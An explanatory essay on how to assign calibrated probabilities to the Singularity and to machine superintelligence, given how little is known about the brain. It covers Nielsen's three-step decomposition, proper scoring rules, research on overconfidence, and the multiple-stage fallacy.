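# Calibration and overconfidence in estimating whether machine superintelligence is feasible, given how little is understood about the brain

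## What is being estimated, and why the brain comes into it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point in history when people build machines as intelligent as themselves, those machines raise their own intelligence far beyond ours, and the world changes beyond recognition. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed versions of the idea since the 1950s. Informed people still disagree about how likely it is, with some certain it is nonsense and others calling it close to inevitable. Both groups formed their views when nobody could explain in any detail how the brain produces intelligence.

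The name owes its currency to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who presented an essay on the subject at a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that it would surprise him if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The physicist Michael Nielsen later reduced the story to a sequence of three events. As Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, sets it out:

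- A: People build computers of at least human intelligence, say within 100 years.
- B: Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far exceed human beings.
- C: This transforms the world so thoroughly that a new period begins, which Vinge called the post-human era.

Self-improvement of this kind (B) depends on the machines existing first (A), and the transformation (C) depends on the self-improvement. Nielsen set the hundred-year limit, which is much looser than Vinge's. Vinge also counted four routes to superhuman intelligence, of which Nielsen kept only computers. The other three were computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

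Event C is the vaguest of the three. Nielsen first described the transformed world as "utterly unrecognizable". When readers objected, he said he regretted the phrase and had meant that human beings would lose their place as the most intelligent species on Earth. That meaning is very close to B. C adds something to B only if it means that the world itself changes, not just the ranking of intelligences in it.

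The reasoning behind B is older than the name. The statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good thought it more probable than not that people would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

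Human-level AI, in this debate, means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence means a machine far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Neither definition requires the machine to be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that consciousness can be left out because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. He uses "singularity" more narrowly than Nielsen does, to mean only the intelligence explosion, so people who say they do or do not believe in the singularity may mean different things.

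### Skeptics and enthusiasts

A skeptic is someone who gives the Singularity a low probability, and an enthusiast is someone who gives it a high probability. Neither term implies that the person is right. An enthusiast may not want the Singularity to happen, because its possible outcomes, as Vinge listed them, include human extinction.

Good and Vinge were enthusiasts in this sense, as is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did the most to popularize the idea and put the date at around 2045. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a more urgent version now common among people who work on AI and its safety. They expect that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, that this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any human, and that radical change will follow very soon after. These steps are recognizably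 Nielsen's, but on a much shorter timescale than his hundred years.

Skeptics have less in common, because a person can reject the sequence at any step. The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. But in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) doubted that such machines would set off runaway growth, and suspected that people might have to program much of the improvement "painfully ourselves". The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the assumption that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. The economist John Quiggin doubts the schedule. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power,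 as something always twenty years away. Williams, also a skeptic, concedes that the enthusiasts are probably right about the direction of events but disputes the speed and scale.

Some people fit neither label well. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability before 2100 at somewhere over one-half.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, studied the dispute over whether AI will transform society and concluded that the two sides differ mainly in how they read the history of technological change. This would help explain why people who look at the same systems can reach such different estimates.

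### Possible, achievable, and by when

"Is superintelligence feasible?" can mean several things. Superintelligence is feasible in principle if the laws of nature allow it, feasible in practice if human engineers could build it, and feasible by a given date if they will build it by then. Each of these implies the one before it, but not the one after, so a consistent person's probabilities cannot rise from the first to the third. Someone could consistently hold that superintelligence is 99 percent likely to be possible in principle, 70 percent likely to be within the reach of engineers, and 5 percent likely to exist by 2040. Whether this person seems enthusiastic or skeptical would depend on which figure is being discussed.

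People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, is feasible even in principle. They call it "mathematically impossible" because no model that people can make captures the complex systems from which intelligence arises. But in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate their central argument as a claim about practice, that the necessary models "are not and will not become achievable". This may be true, but it requires less proof, because showing that our kinds of model fall short doesn't show that every possible machine would.

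Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country which forbids it merely leaves it to someone else. Even if he was right, the argument shows that people will eventually build what they are able to build, but not when. He based his predicted dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

The psychologist Steven Pinker reasoned in the other direction, from forecasts of when technologies will arrive to what is possible. In a 2008 passage that Walsh quotes, Pinker said there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and pointed to the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars that futurists had promised in his childhood and that never arrived. These failures are some reason to distrust such forecasts, but they provide little evidence about what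 is possible, since no law of nature forbids a domed city and people just did not build them.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues accuse the whole field of AI of a slide of this sort. They say researchers began with the theoretical possibility of explaining human thought as computation, inferred that they could build human-like thought in practice, and then presented the result as inevitable in the short term. The paper also offers a proof that the task is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation it needs grows beyond what is feasible. A reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), points out that the proof establishes that some patterns of behavior are too hard to learn, but not that human behavior is one of them.

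### Credence, prior and conditional probability

The numbers in this debate are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, because there is no record of past Singularities from which to calculate a probability, as insurers have for house fires. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in a claim finds it about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red.

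An example shows how credences work. A commuter has kept a log of 100 winter mornings. Her train was late on 30 of them. It had snowed on 20 of those 30 mornings, and on 10 of the 70 when the train was on time. One morning, before she looks out of the window, her credence that the train will be late is 0.30. This is her prior, the credence she holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Then she sees snow. The train was late on 20 of the 30 snowy mornings in her log, so her credence rises to about 0.67. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event (a late train) assuming that another has happened (snow).

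Suppose that she misses her connection on half of the mornings when the train is late, and never otherwise. Before she looks outside, her credence that she will miss it is 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.15. The 0.5 is a conditional probability as well, and it stays at 0.5 however rarely the train is late. People forget this when they argue about the Singularity. A skeptic who thinks human-level machines very unlikely can still agree with Good that such machines, if they existed, would improve themselves. For this skeptic, the probability of B given A is high, even though the probability of B is low.

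The commuter can estimate from her log, but there is no record of a hundred civilizations that tried to build thinking machines. Priors about superintelligence therefore have to come from argument, analogy and judgment, and the two sides first disagree over these priors. When Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary, he means that its prior probability is low, so only strong evidence could make it credible. Evidence can raise a low prior, but not a prior of exactly zero. Gizmodo recounts that Good, who did not believe in God, gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any turned up.

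### Why the brain entered the debate

The brain matters in arguments about feasibility in principle because it is the one known case of general intelligence. In an interview quoted in the Queensland Brain Institute's *How the brain inspires AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory DeepMind, called it the only existing proof that the kind of intelligence his company was trying to build is possible.

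The brain entered arguments about whether superintelligence can be built in practice because, for decades, many researchers assumed that whoever built an intelligent machine would first have to understand the brain or copy it. Good wrote in the summary of his 1965 paper that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of "the human brain or human thought or both", and he proposed a theory of how groups of neurons combine as a step towards it. He also guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The researchers' assumption had some historical basis. As Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, notes, the idea that networks of simple elements can perform remarkable computations originated in neuroscience before it came to dominate AI.

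The belief that general intelligence would require a fundamentally new scientific insight lasted a long time and was still mainstream in the 2010s. *What is the future of intelligence?* reports that its author, who then led a Google Research team training artificial neural networks, was sure such an insight was needed and thought neuroscience would probably inspire it.

If the expectation is right, ignorance of the brain leads directly to uncertainty about machines. For example, Vinge's essay describes a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds could exist on non-biological hardware, but they disagreed about how much computing power a brain has, which anyone forecasting from hardware trends needed to know. One minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within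 a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants accepted an estimate that put parity ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, the Singularity might never come. The two minorities' estimates differed by a factor of ten million.

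### The reasonable skeptic and the reasonable enthusiast

Nielsen, co-author of the standard textbook on quantum computing, published his essay on his blog on January 12, 2011. Intelligent people had told him with utter certainty that the Singularity was "complete tosh", while others were just as certain that it should be among humanity's central concerns. He asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could hold, without trying to settle which side was right.

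To find the range, Nielsen imagined a skeptic and an enthusiast who both admit the limits of what anyone understands about the human brain and computer intelligence, and so avoid overconfidence in their predictions. His main premise is that giving a very high or very low probability amounts to claiming knowledge. Someone who says that human-level AI has a 1 percent chance within a century implies a deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with what computers do, and Nielsen did not believe anyone had such insight. He arrived at 0.2 percent for the skeptic and just over 70 percent for the enthusiast, and regarded both as extreme positions.

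Several readers thought Nielsen had drawn the wrong lesson from ignorance. One said it was premature to put any probability on the Singularity. Nielsen replied that people who dismiss it as nonsense have already assigned it a very low probability, and that he had written the essay largely to see whether they could justify that figure. Another reader argued that the less one knows, the wider the range should be, in this case from one in a billion to practical certainty. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that, "given our current ignorance", there seemed to him relatively little worth saying about the subject.

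All of them accept that nobody knows how the brain does what it does. They disagree about whether someone who accepts this can reasonably hold any view on the feasibility of machine superintelligence, has no basis for a particular view, or, as Nielsen thought, should give it a probability well away from both zero and one.

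## Calibration and overconfidence

Psychologists have found many times that when people say how sure they are of something, they are usually too sure. Nielsen used these findings to support his premise that anyone who gives the Singularity an extreme probability is claiming knowledge that nobody has. But the psychologists mostly studied spelling, trivia and other questions whose answers they could look up. Their results do not obviously apply to a single event that might happen in the next hundred years.

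### What calibration means

A person is calibrated if, in the long run, the claims she gives a certain probability turn out to be true that often. For example, 80 percent of the claims she gives an 80 percent probability should be true. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), who set out this definition in their review *Calibration of Probabilities*, would call her overconfident if only 70 percent of those claims were true and underconfident if 95 percent were. Someone who gives a 1 percent probability to events that happen 10 percent of the time is also overconfident, because she is 99 percent sure that each one won't happen and is right only 90 percent of the time.

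Calibration is only one of the qualities people want in a forecaster. If it rains on 3 days out of 10, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her forecasts lack accuracy, which is how close each forecast comes to what happens, and sharpness, which is how close the forecasts are to 0 or 100 percent. A colleague who says 90 percent on some mornings and 5 percent on others is sharper. He will also be more accurate if he can tell wet days from dry ones, but overconfident if he can't.

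People do not always state the probabilities they believe. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have been hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. If so, the forecasters' beliefs could have been well calibrated even though their statements were not. Similarly, a researcher who fears ridicule may publicly state a lower probability of the Singularity than he believes, and one who is raising money may state a higher one.

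### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way of scoring forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to hedge. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score based on the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one forecast is the square of this gap, and a forecaster's overall score is the average. Lower is better. Someone who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. (Brier added the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his own figures are twice as large.)

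To see why the score encourages honesty, suppose that an event has a chance q of happening and that a forecaster states the probability p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change q(1 − q), which depends only on the event. The other term, (p − q)², is the squared gap between her stated probability and the true chance, so it is zero only if she states q exactly. She doesn't know q, but her credence is her best estimate of it, so she should always expect her best score from stating that credence. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Brier warned that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he tried to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

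Excessive caution also worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 percent. A forecaster who says 1 percent has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01², or 0.0099. One who says 10 percent, perhaps to seem modest, has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.90² + 0.99 × 0.10², or 0.018, which is nearly twice as bad. A moderate probability for the Singularity is therefore not automatically safe, since 10 percent is a mistake if the evidence supports 1 percent.

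The meteorologist Allan Murphy later split the Brier score into three parts, one for how uncertain the events are and two for different forecasting skills. Miscalibration raises the score, and resolution, the ability to sort events into groups that happen more or less often than average, lowers it. The person who says 30 percent every morning has no miscalibration and no resolution, and she scores 0.21. Brier printed ten real forecasts from a period in which it rained three times, and they scored 0.095 on the same scale.

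The Brier score barely penalizes some large errors about rare events. If the true chance is 1 percent and a forecaster says one in a million, her expected score is 0.0100, hardly worse than the best possible, even though her figure is 10,000 times too low. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes such errors much more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

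| Stated probability (true chance 1 percent) | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.0180 | 0.127 |
| 1 percent | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| One in a million | 0.0100 | 0.138 |

If the true chance of the Singularity is 1 percent, an estimate of one in a million has a slightly worse expected logarithmic score than an estimate of 10 percent, but a much better expected Brier score. Two people who agreed on the 1 percent figure could therefore still disagree about whether the person who dismissed the Singularity or the person who hedged had made the bigger mistake.

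### How overconfident people are

In the 1960 experiment that Nielsen cites, the psychologists Adams and Adams asked people to spell difficult words and estimate the probability that they had spelled each one correctly. When people said they were 100 percent certain, they were right only about 80 percent of the time.

In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran a series of experiments on people who were virtually certain of their answers. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) gives the example of a question asking whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants chose an answer and then stated the probability, from 50 to 100 percent, that it was correct. Their confidence consistently exceeded their accuracy. Researchers have also let people state more extreme odds on questions with two possible answers. According to the blog Slate Star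 Codex, people who put their chance of being wrong at 1 in 100,000 were wrong about 15 percent of the time, and those who put it at one in a million were wrong about 5 percent of the time. Their confidence carried some information, since the surer group made fewer errors, but that group was still wrong 50,000 times as often as it claimed.

People do no better when they give ranges. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, participants estimated unknown quantities by giving ranges meant to contain the true value 98 percent of the time. The true value fell outside the range in 20 to 50 percent of cases, instead of 2 percent. A range of dates for the arrival of human-level AI is a judgment of this type.

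Moore and Healy argue that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means thinking one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. Overplacement means wrongly thinking one is better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that one's beliefs are correct. To measure all three at once, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each. The students stated how likely they thought each possible score was, both for themselves and for another participant chosen at random, and were paid by a squared-error rule like Brier's.

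On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores (they averaged 0.71 and thought they had scored 1.50) but underrated themselves compared with others. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their scores (they averaged 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64) but overrated themselves compared with others. Only overprecision, or being too sure of one's estimates, appeared at every level of difficulty. The ranges that students were about 90 percent sure of contained the true score 73 percent of the time. Before students saw the quiz, when they knew least, their ranges contained it only 55 percent of the time.

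One of Nielsen's readers wondered whether people in overconfidence experiments were misreporting their beliefs because they had no incentive to be honest. Moore and Healy's students were still overconfident even though they had such an incentive.

Nielsen accuses people who give extreme probabilities mainly of overprecision. People in this debate can make the other errors too. An engineer may overestimate her own laboratory's chance of building human-level AI, and people on either side may assume, without checking, that they are better forecasters than their opponents. But we can't tell from either error whether a particular credence is too close to zero or one.

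### Easy questions and trick questions

People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In a 1962 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Oskamp showed psychology students, trainee clinicians and experienced clinicians the personality-test profiles of hospital patients and asked whether each patient had come in for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall, but on the easy profiles they were right 87 percent of the time and only 83 percent confident.

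Moore and Healy think sensible reasoning could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a student expects to get 5 questions out of 10 right and finishes the quiz feeling that she got 9. She knows her feeling may be wrong, so she guesses 8. If she did get 9, she will look underconfident. After an unexpectedly hard quiz, the same adjustment would make her look overconfident. This explains why people overestimate or underestimate their scores, but Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory does little to explain overprecision.

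Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people are good judges of their own knowledge, and that experimenters made them look overconfident by choosing unusually difficult or misleading questions. For example, almost everyone wrongly says that New York is farther north than Rome. Assuming that the city with colder winters is farther north gives the right answer for most pairs of cities, but quiz writers favor pairs for which such rules fail.

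To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 German students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The students were 66.7 percent confident on average and got 52.9 percent right. The same students answered 300 questions about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, with the cities drawn at random from all those with more than 100,000 people. On these questions the students were no longer overconfident on average, as the theory predicted. But even here, the answers they called 100 percent certain were right only 90.8 percent of the time.

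After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge set, these estimates were off by only about one answer on average, although the same students had been overconfident about individual answers. They seem to have known roughly how often they were right on such quizzes, but not to have used that knowledge when judging each answer.

All this weakens the step from "people are overconfident" to "extreme probabilities for the Singularity are overconfident". The laboratory results would justify moving an extreme credence toward the middle if the Singularity is a hard or misleading question, but not if it is an easy one, and skeptics and enthusiasts disagree about which it is. A skeptic may see another outlandish prediction, of a kind that ordinary judgment handles well, in which case a very low credence might even be underconfident.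 An enthusiast may think this is the rare case in which distrust of outlandish predictions leads people astray. People also argue about the Singularity because it is so striking, not because it was picked at random from claims about the future, and the experiments don't show how that affects their judgment.

The experiments also used questions with two answers, one of which was correct, so a person who knew nothing should have said 50 percent. There is no agreement on what probability such a person should give the Singularity.

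### Calibration for an event that happens once

The Singularity will happen once or not at all, so nobody can check a probability assigned to it by counting how often such events occur. As Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, if someone gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and the claim turns out to be false, that alone does not show that the probability was wrong, since 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance that the claim is false. But if she had given 0.7 to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 had come true, that would show that her probabilities were wrong.

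A single outcome can still be strong evidence against an extreme probability estimate. Nielsen's skeptic puts the probability of a Singularity within a hundred years, by 2111, at 0.2 percent, and his enthusiast puts it at just over 70 percent. If it happens by then, the enthusiast will have given that outcome more than 350 times the probability the skeptic did. If it doesn't, the skeptic will have given that outcome less than four times the probability the enthusiast did, so the enthusiast's estimate would be discredited far less than the skeptic's would be by a Singularity. Either result would come too late to help anyone decide what to believe now.

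People can treat calibration as a habit. Someone who gives the Singularity a 1 percent chance is 99 percent sure that it won't happen. If she is calibrated, about one in a hundred of the claims she is that sure of will be wrong, and her record on the others is some evidence about whether to trust her on this one. Slate Star Codex interprets one-off probabilities this way, so a person who says one in a million is claiming that she could make a million similar statements and expect to be wrong only once. It is hard to decide which statements are similar. A good record on trivia is easy to get but not very relevant, and no one has had time to build a record on hundred-year predictions about technology, which would be very relevant.

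The alternative is to score people on nearer milestones, such as when a machine will first pass a particular test. Some of these forecasts can already be checked. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the forecasting of human-level AI for the research organization RAND, concluded in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field still "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". Milestones also test some parts of Nielsen's sequence much better than others. A person who correctly predicts when machines will pass examinations has shown some understanding of progress toward human-level AI (A), but very little understanding of whether such machines would then rapidly improve themselves (B) or transform the world (C).

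One reason to doubt that good short-range scores would carry over is that short-range forecasters get prompt feedback. Scott Plous, in his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, lists groups who seem to show little or no overconfidence: expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters. All of them regularly find out whether they were right. In the Weather Bureau's rain forecasts for 1967 and 1968, the stated probabilities for the nearest period differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points. For a later period the difference was 5 points, and the forecasters used high probabilities less often. They had evidently learned to be more cautious about the later period, but they could learn this because they soon found out whether those forecasts were right too.

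The skill also seems to depend on the task. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that people they had trained to be better calibrated improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. If practice on one kind of quiz does not always help with another, a good record on one-year political questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a century of technology. Many political questions are also about whether something will change within a few months, and a forecaster can do well on these by usually answering "probably not". The same habit would lead her to give the Singularity a low probability whether or not that was justified.

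Finally, forecasts about AI are not independent of each other. Suppose that someone gives 90 percent to each of ten claims, all of which depend on her belief that progress in AI will soon slow down. She may be right about all ten and look underconfident if it does slow down, or be wrong about all ten and look very overconfident if it doesn't. Either way, we would learn little from her score about her judgment in general, because the ten claims amount to little more than one. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, examined the conditions under which a person whose probabilities are consistent should expect to be calibrated, and concluded that efforts to train people in calibration "may be misplaced".

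## Estimating the Singularity in three steps

Nobody has a record of forecasting Singularities, so Nielsen broke the event into three parts that people might find easier to judge: whether engineers will build human-level machines within a century (A), whether those machines would rapidly improve themselves (B), and whether that would transform the world (C). Multiplying the three probabilities gives a probability for the whole sequence. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on how many parts a person divides the event into.

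### The calculation

Nielsen's equation is

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) is the conditional probability of B given A. In general, the probability that A and B both happen is p(B|A) × p(A). In Nielsen's sequence B can't happen without A, so "A and B both happen" is the same event as "B happens", and p(B) = p(B|A) × p(A). C can't happen without B either, so p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B). Putting the two together gives the equation. Nielsen compared it to the rule that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². It is an identity, which means that it holds whatever numbers a person puts in, as long as each event requires the one before.

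He then proposed a range for each of the three probabilities, and a narrower range for people with moderate views.

| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A: human-level machines within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, if A happens | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, if B happens | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| The Singularity (all three multiplied) | 0.002 to 0.729 | 0.012 to 0.512 |

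For A, Nielsen could imagine a skeptic saying 0.2, but he thought anyone who said 0.01 was claiming knowledge nobody had. He ruled out 0.99 for similar reasons, since intelligence might depend on an unknown physical effect that is extraordinarily hard to engineer. He also saw at least a few percent chance that civilization would suffer a major setback within the century, because nearly all past civilizations lasted no more than a few centuries. For B, he allowed for an unknown bottleneck that would stop machines from improving themselves.

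Nielsen set the lower limit for C at 0.2 to allow for two kinds of skeptic. Some people he had met doubted that superintelligent machines would take any interest in us. Others thought that faster theoretical discoveries would change little, because a lack of theory is not what holds civilization back. He found neither argument compelling. A reader suggested a lower limit of 0.5, which would raise the low end of the overall estimate to 0.5 percent. Nielsen called the case for it very plausible and said he wouldn't quibble with the result.

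Even 0.5 may be too low for the third probability. Nielsen's later explanation of C makes it almost the same event as B, so the probability should be close to 1. The range for the Singularity then becomes roughly 1 to 81 percent.

Nielsen found the low end of his result striking, because even one chance in 500 is "edging into the realm of a serious possibility". Someone with less extreme views would estimate a few percent or more, which is high for an event that would end the human era. He concluded that people mock the Singularity mainly because it sounds like science fiction, and that anyone who dismisses it needs a deep and careful argument for why it won't happen.

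### Why three?

The first reader to comment on the essay suspected a trick, writing that if every reasonable probability lies between 1/5 and 4/5, the product of three of them must lie between (1/5)³ and (4/5)³, whatever the subject. Nielsen replied that he hadn't said every reasonable probability fell in that range, and that he could easily think of events with more extreme probabilities.

Another anonymous reader, Anon2, turned the suspicion into an argument by splitting A into three steps: people build human-level computers, they let at least one of them run without restrictions that cancel out its intelligence, and no catastrophe destroys both the machines and the people who could rebuild them. Nobody has deep insight into any of these steps, so by Nielsen's reasoning a skeptic could apparently put the probability of each as low as 0.1. But then the lower limit for A falls from 0.1 to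 0.001, and the lower limit for the Singularity falls from one in 500 to one in 50,000. To keep A at 0.1, the skeptic would have to give each step a probability of about 0.46 (the cube root of 0.1), which is surprisingly high for someone who is supposed to be as doubtful as reason allows.

The next table shows what happens if 0.1 to 0.9 is the reasonable range for every step, however many there are.

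| Number of steps | Lowest product | Highest product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 81 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 73 percent |
| 5 | 0.001 percent | 59 percent |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 35 percent |

If Nielsen had treated the Singularity as a single event, the lowest reasonable estimate he allowed skeptics would have been 10 percent. With ten steps, it would have been practically zero. The range also becomes less informative with each added step. One reader multiplied the moderate range of 1 to 50 percent by another 1 to 50 percent, for the chance that a Singularity would wipe out most life on Earth, and got 0.01 to 25 percent. The extra step raised the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom from 50 to 2,500.

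Nielsen's first defense was that adding steps doesn't change the total probability. Suppose someone inserts a step B′, that the machines take an interest in the physical world, between B and C. Then p(C|B) = p(C|B′) × p(B′|B). This is true for someone whose probabilities are already consistent, but it doesn't help her choose them. As Anon2 pointed out, if she gives both new steps Nielsen's range of 0.2 to 0.9, the range for p(C|B) drops to between 0.04 and 0.81.

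His second defense was better. Suppose that four more conditions have to hold after people build the first human-level machine, and that the skeptic gives each one 0.5. The product of the four is 1/16. The skeptic is now committed to saying that if people build such machines, there is a more than 93 percent chance that they will keep them under lock and key. Nielsen called this absurdly high, since people have almost never managed to do that with an important technology. The nearest example he could think of was the encryption method RSA, and it did not stay secret for very long. (Anon2 thought nuclear weapons were a partial exception.)

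Anon2 tried again with a longer chain, with separate steps for inventing the software, building powerful enough hardware, finding someone with the permission and motive to combine them, and letting the program run long enough to become intelligent. Inventors do sometimes fail to combine existing technologies. The ancient Greeks had a steam engine and, Anon2 argued, the other parts of a steamship, but never put them together. Nielsen multiplied the probabilities of the steps between the invention of the software and a working machine and got less than 1 percent. This meant that even if somebody knew how to build a human-level AI, there was a more than 99 percent chance that nobody would. Nielsen didn't think any reasonable person could defend those odds.

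Anyone can apply this test by multiplying the probabilities of a few neighboring steps, putting into words what the result means, and asking whether it is believable. A skeptic who uses Nielsen's lower limits for B and C gets a combined probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, and so must believe that if people build human-level machines, there is a 98 percent chance that no Singularity will follow. Some skeptics would accept this, but it is a strong claim. But the test requires people to judge several steps at once, and Nielsen split up the Singularity because it is hard to judge as a whole.

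Nielsen and Anon2 agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about where the limit of 0.1 comes from. If it comes from ignorance alone, it applies to every step that nobody understands, and a skeptic can make the total as low as she likes by adding steps. If it comes from knowledge of a particular event, such as how rarely technologies stay locked up, it will differ between events, and splitting an event into steps won't lower the total. Nielsen based the limit on this kind of knowledge when he answered Anon2. In the essay, though, he had mostly based it on ignorance, justifying the lower limits for both A and B by saying that nobody had the insight to go lower.

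He did say that he had tried several ways of dividing up A before he published, and could not get much below 0.1 without "a real stretch somewhere". He admitted that he hadn't spent much time on this and that a more careful model might justify a lower figure.

### Doubting every step at once

To reach 0.2 percent, one person has to be as doubtful as possible about all three steps, and few skeptics are. Someone with views like Walsh's, who expects very capable machines but doubts that they would set off runaway growth, might choose 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.9 for C, which gives 8 percent. Someone who thinks human-level machines very unlikely, but accepts Good's argument that such machines would improve themselves, might choose 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which also gives 8 percent. A person who doubts only the final step gets 16 percent. A group of skeptics could therefore doubt every step between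 them without any one of them having reason to give an estimate near 0.2 percent.

A person can doubt all three steps, but she has to combine her doubts carefully, because they may have the same source. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that machine intelligence is hard. If it is hard, A has a 5 percent chance, and so does B if A happens. If it is easy, those chances are both 90 percent. Her probability for A is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.135.

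p(B|A) is the probability of B in a world where people have built human-level machines. People are much more likely to build such machines if doing so is easy, so learning of A should raise her probability that it is easy from 10 to 67 percent. Her probability for B given A is therefore 0.62, and the chance of both is 0.135 × 0.62, or 8.3 percent. If she didn't revise her beliefs after learning of A and gave B the same 0.135, she would get 1.8 percent, which is more than four times too low.

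### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A person commits it when she lists the stages that an event must go through, gives each one a probability, multiplies them, and concludes from the small product that the event is unlikely. Yudkowsky objected that this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that go on to happen.

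His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed "six stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each one, or just under 2 percent for all six. *Democracy's Revenge*, an article from the think tank New America, notes that he had raised his estimate to about 5 percent a month later. According to Morris (2016) in *Fortune*, in early January Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13 percent chance of winning the nomination, which Trump went on to win.

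By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of getting through the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put his chance at 74 percent.

Yudkowsky identified three errors behind such forecasts. The first is failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages having happened. He suspected that Silver, when estimating Trump's chances in the later stages, was picturing the weak candidate he believed in that August, not a candidate who had just won four times. Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than being surprised does. The second error is overlooking alternative routes to the outcome, and so treating stages as necessary when they aren't. The third is that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle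 of the scale, and multiplying many of these always gives a tiny product. A person who wants a low answer will also be tempted to list more stages.

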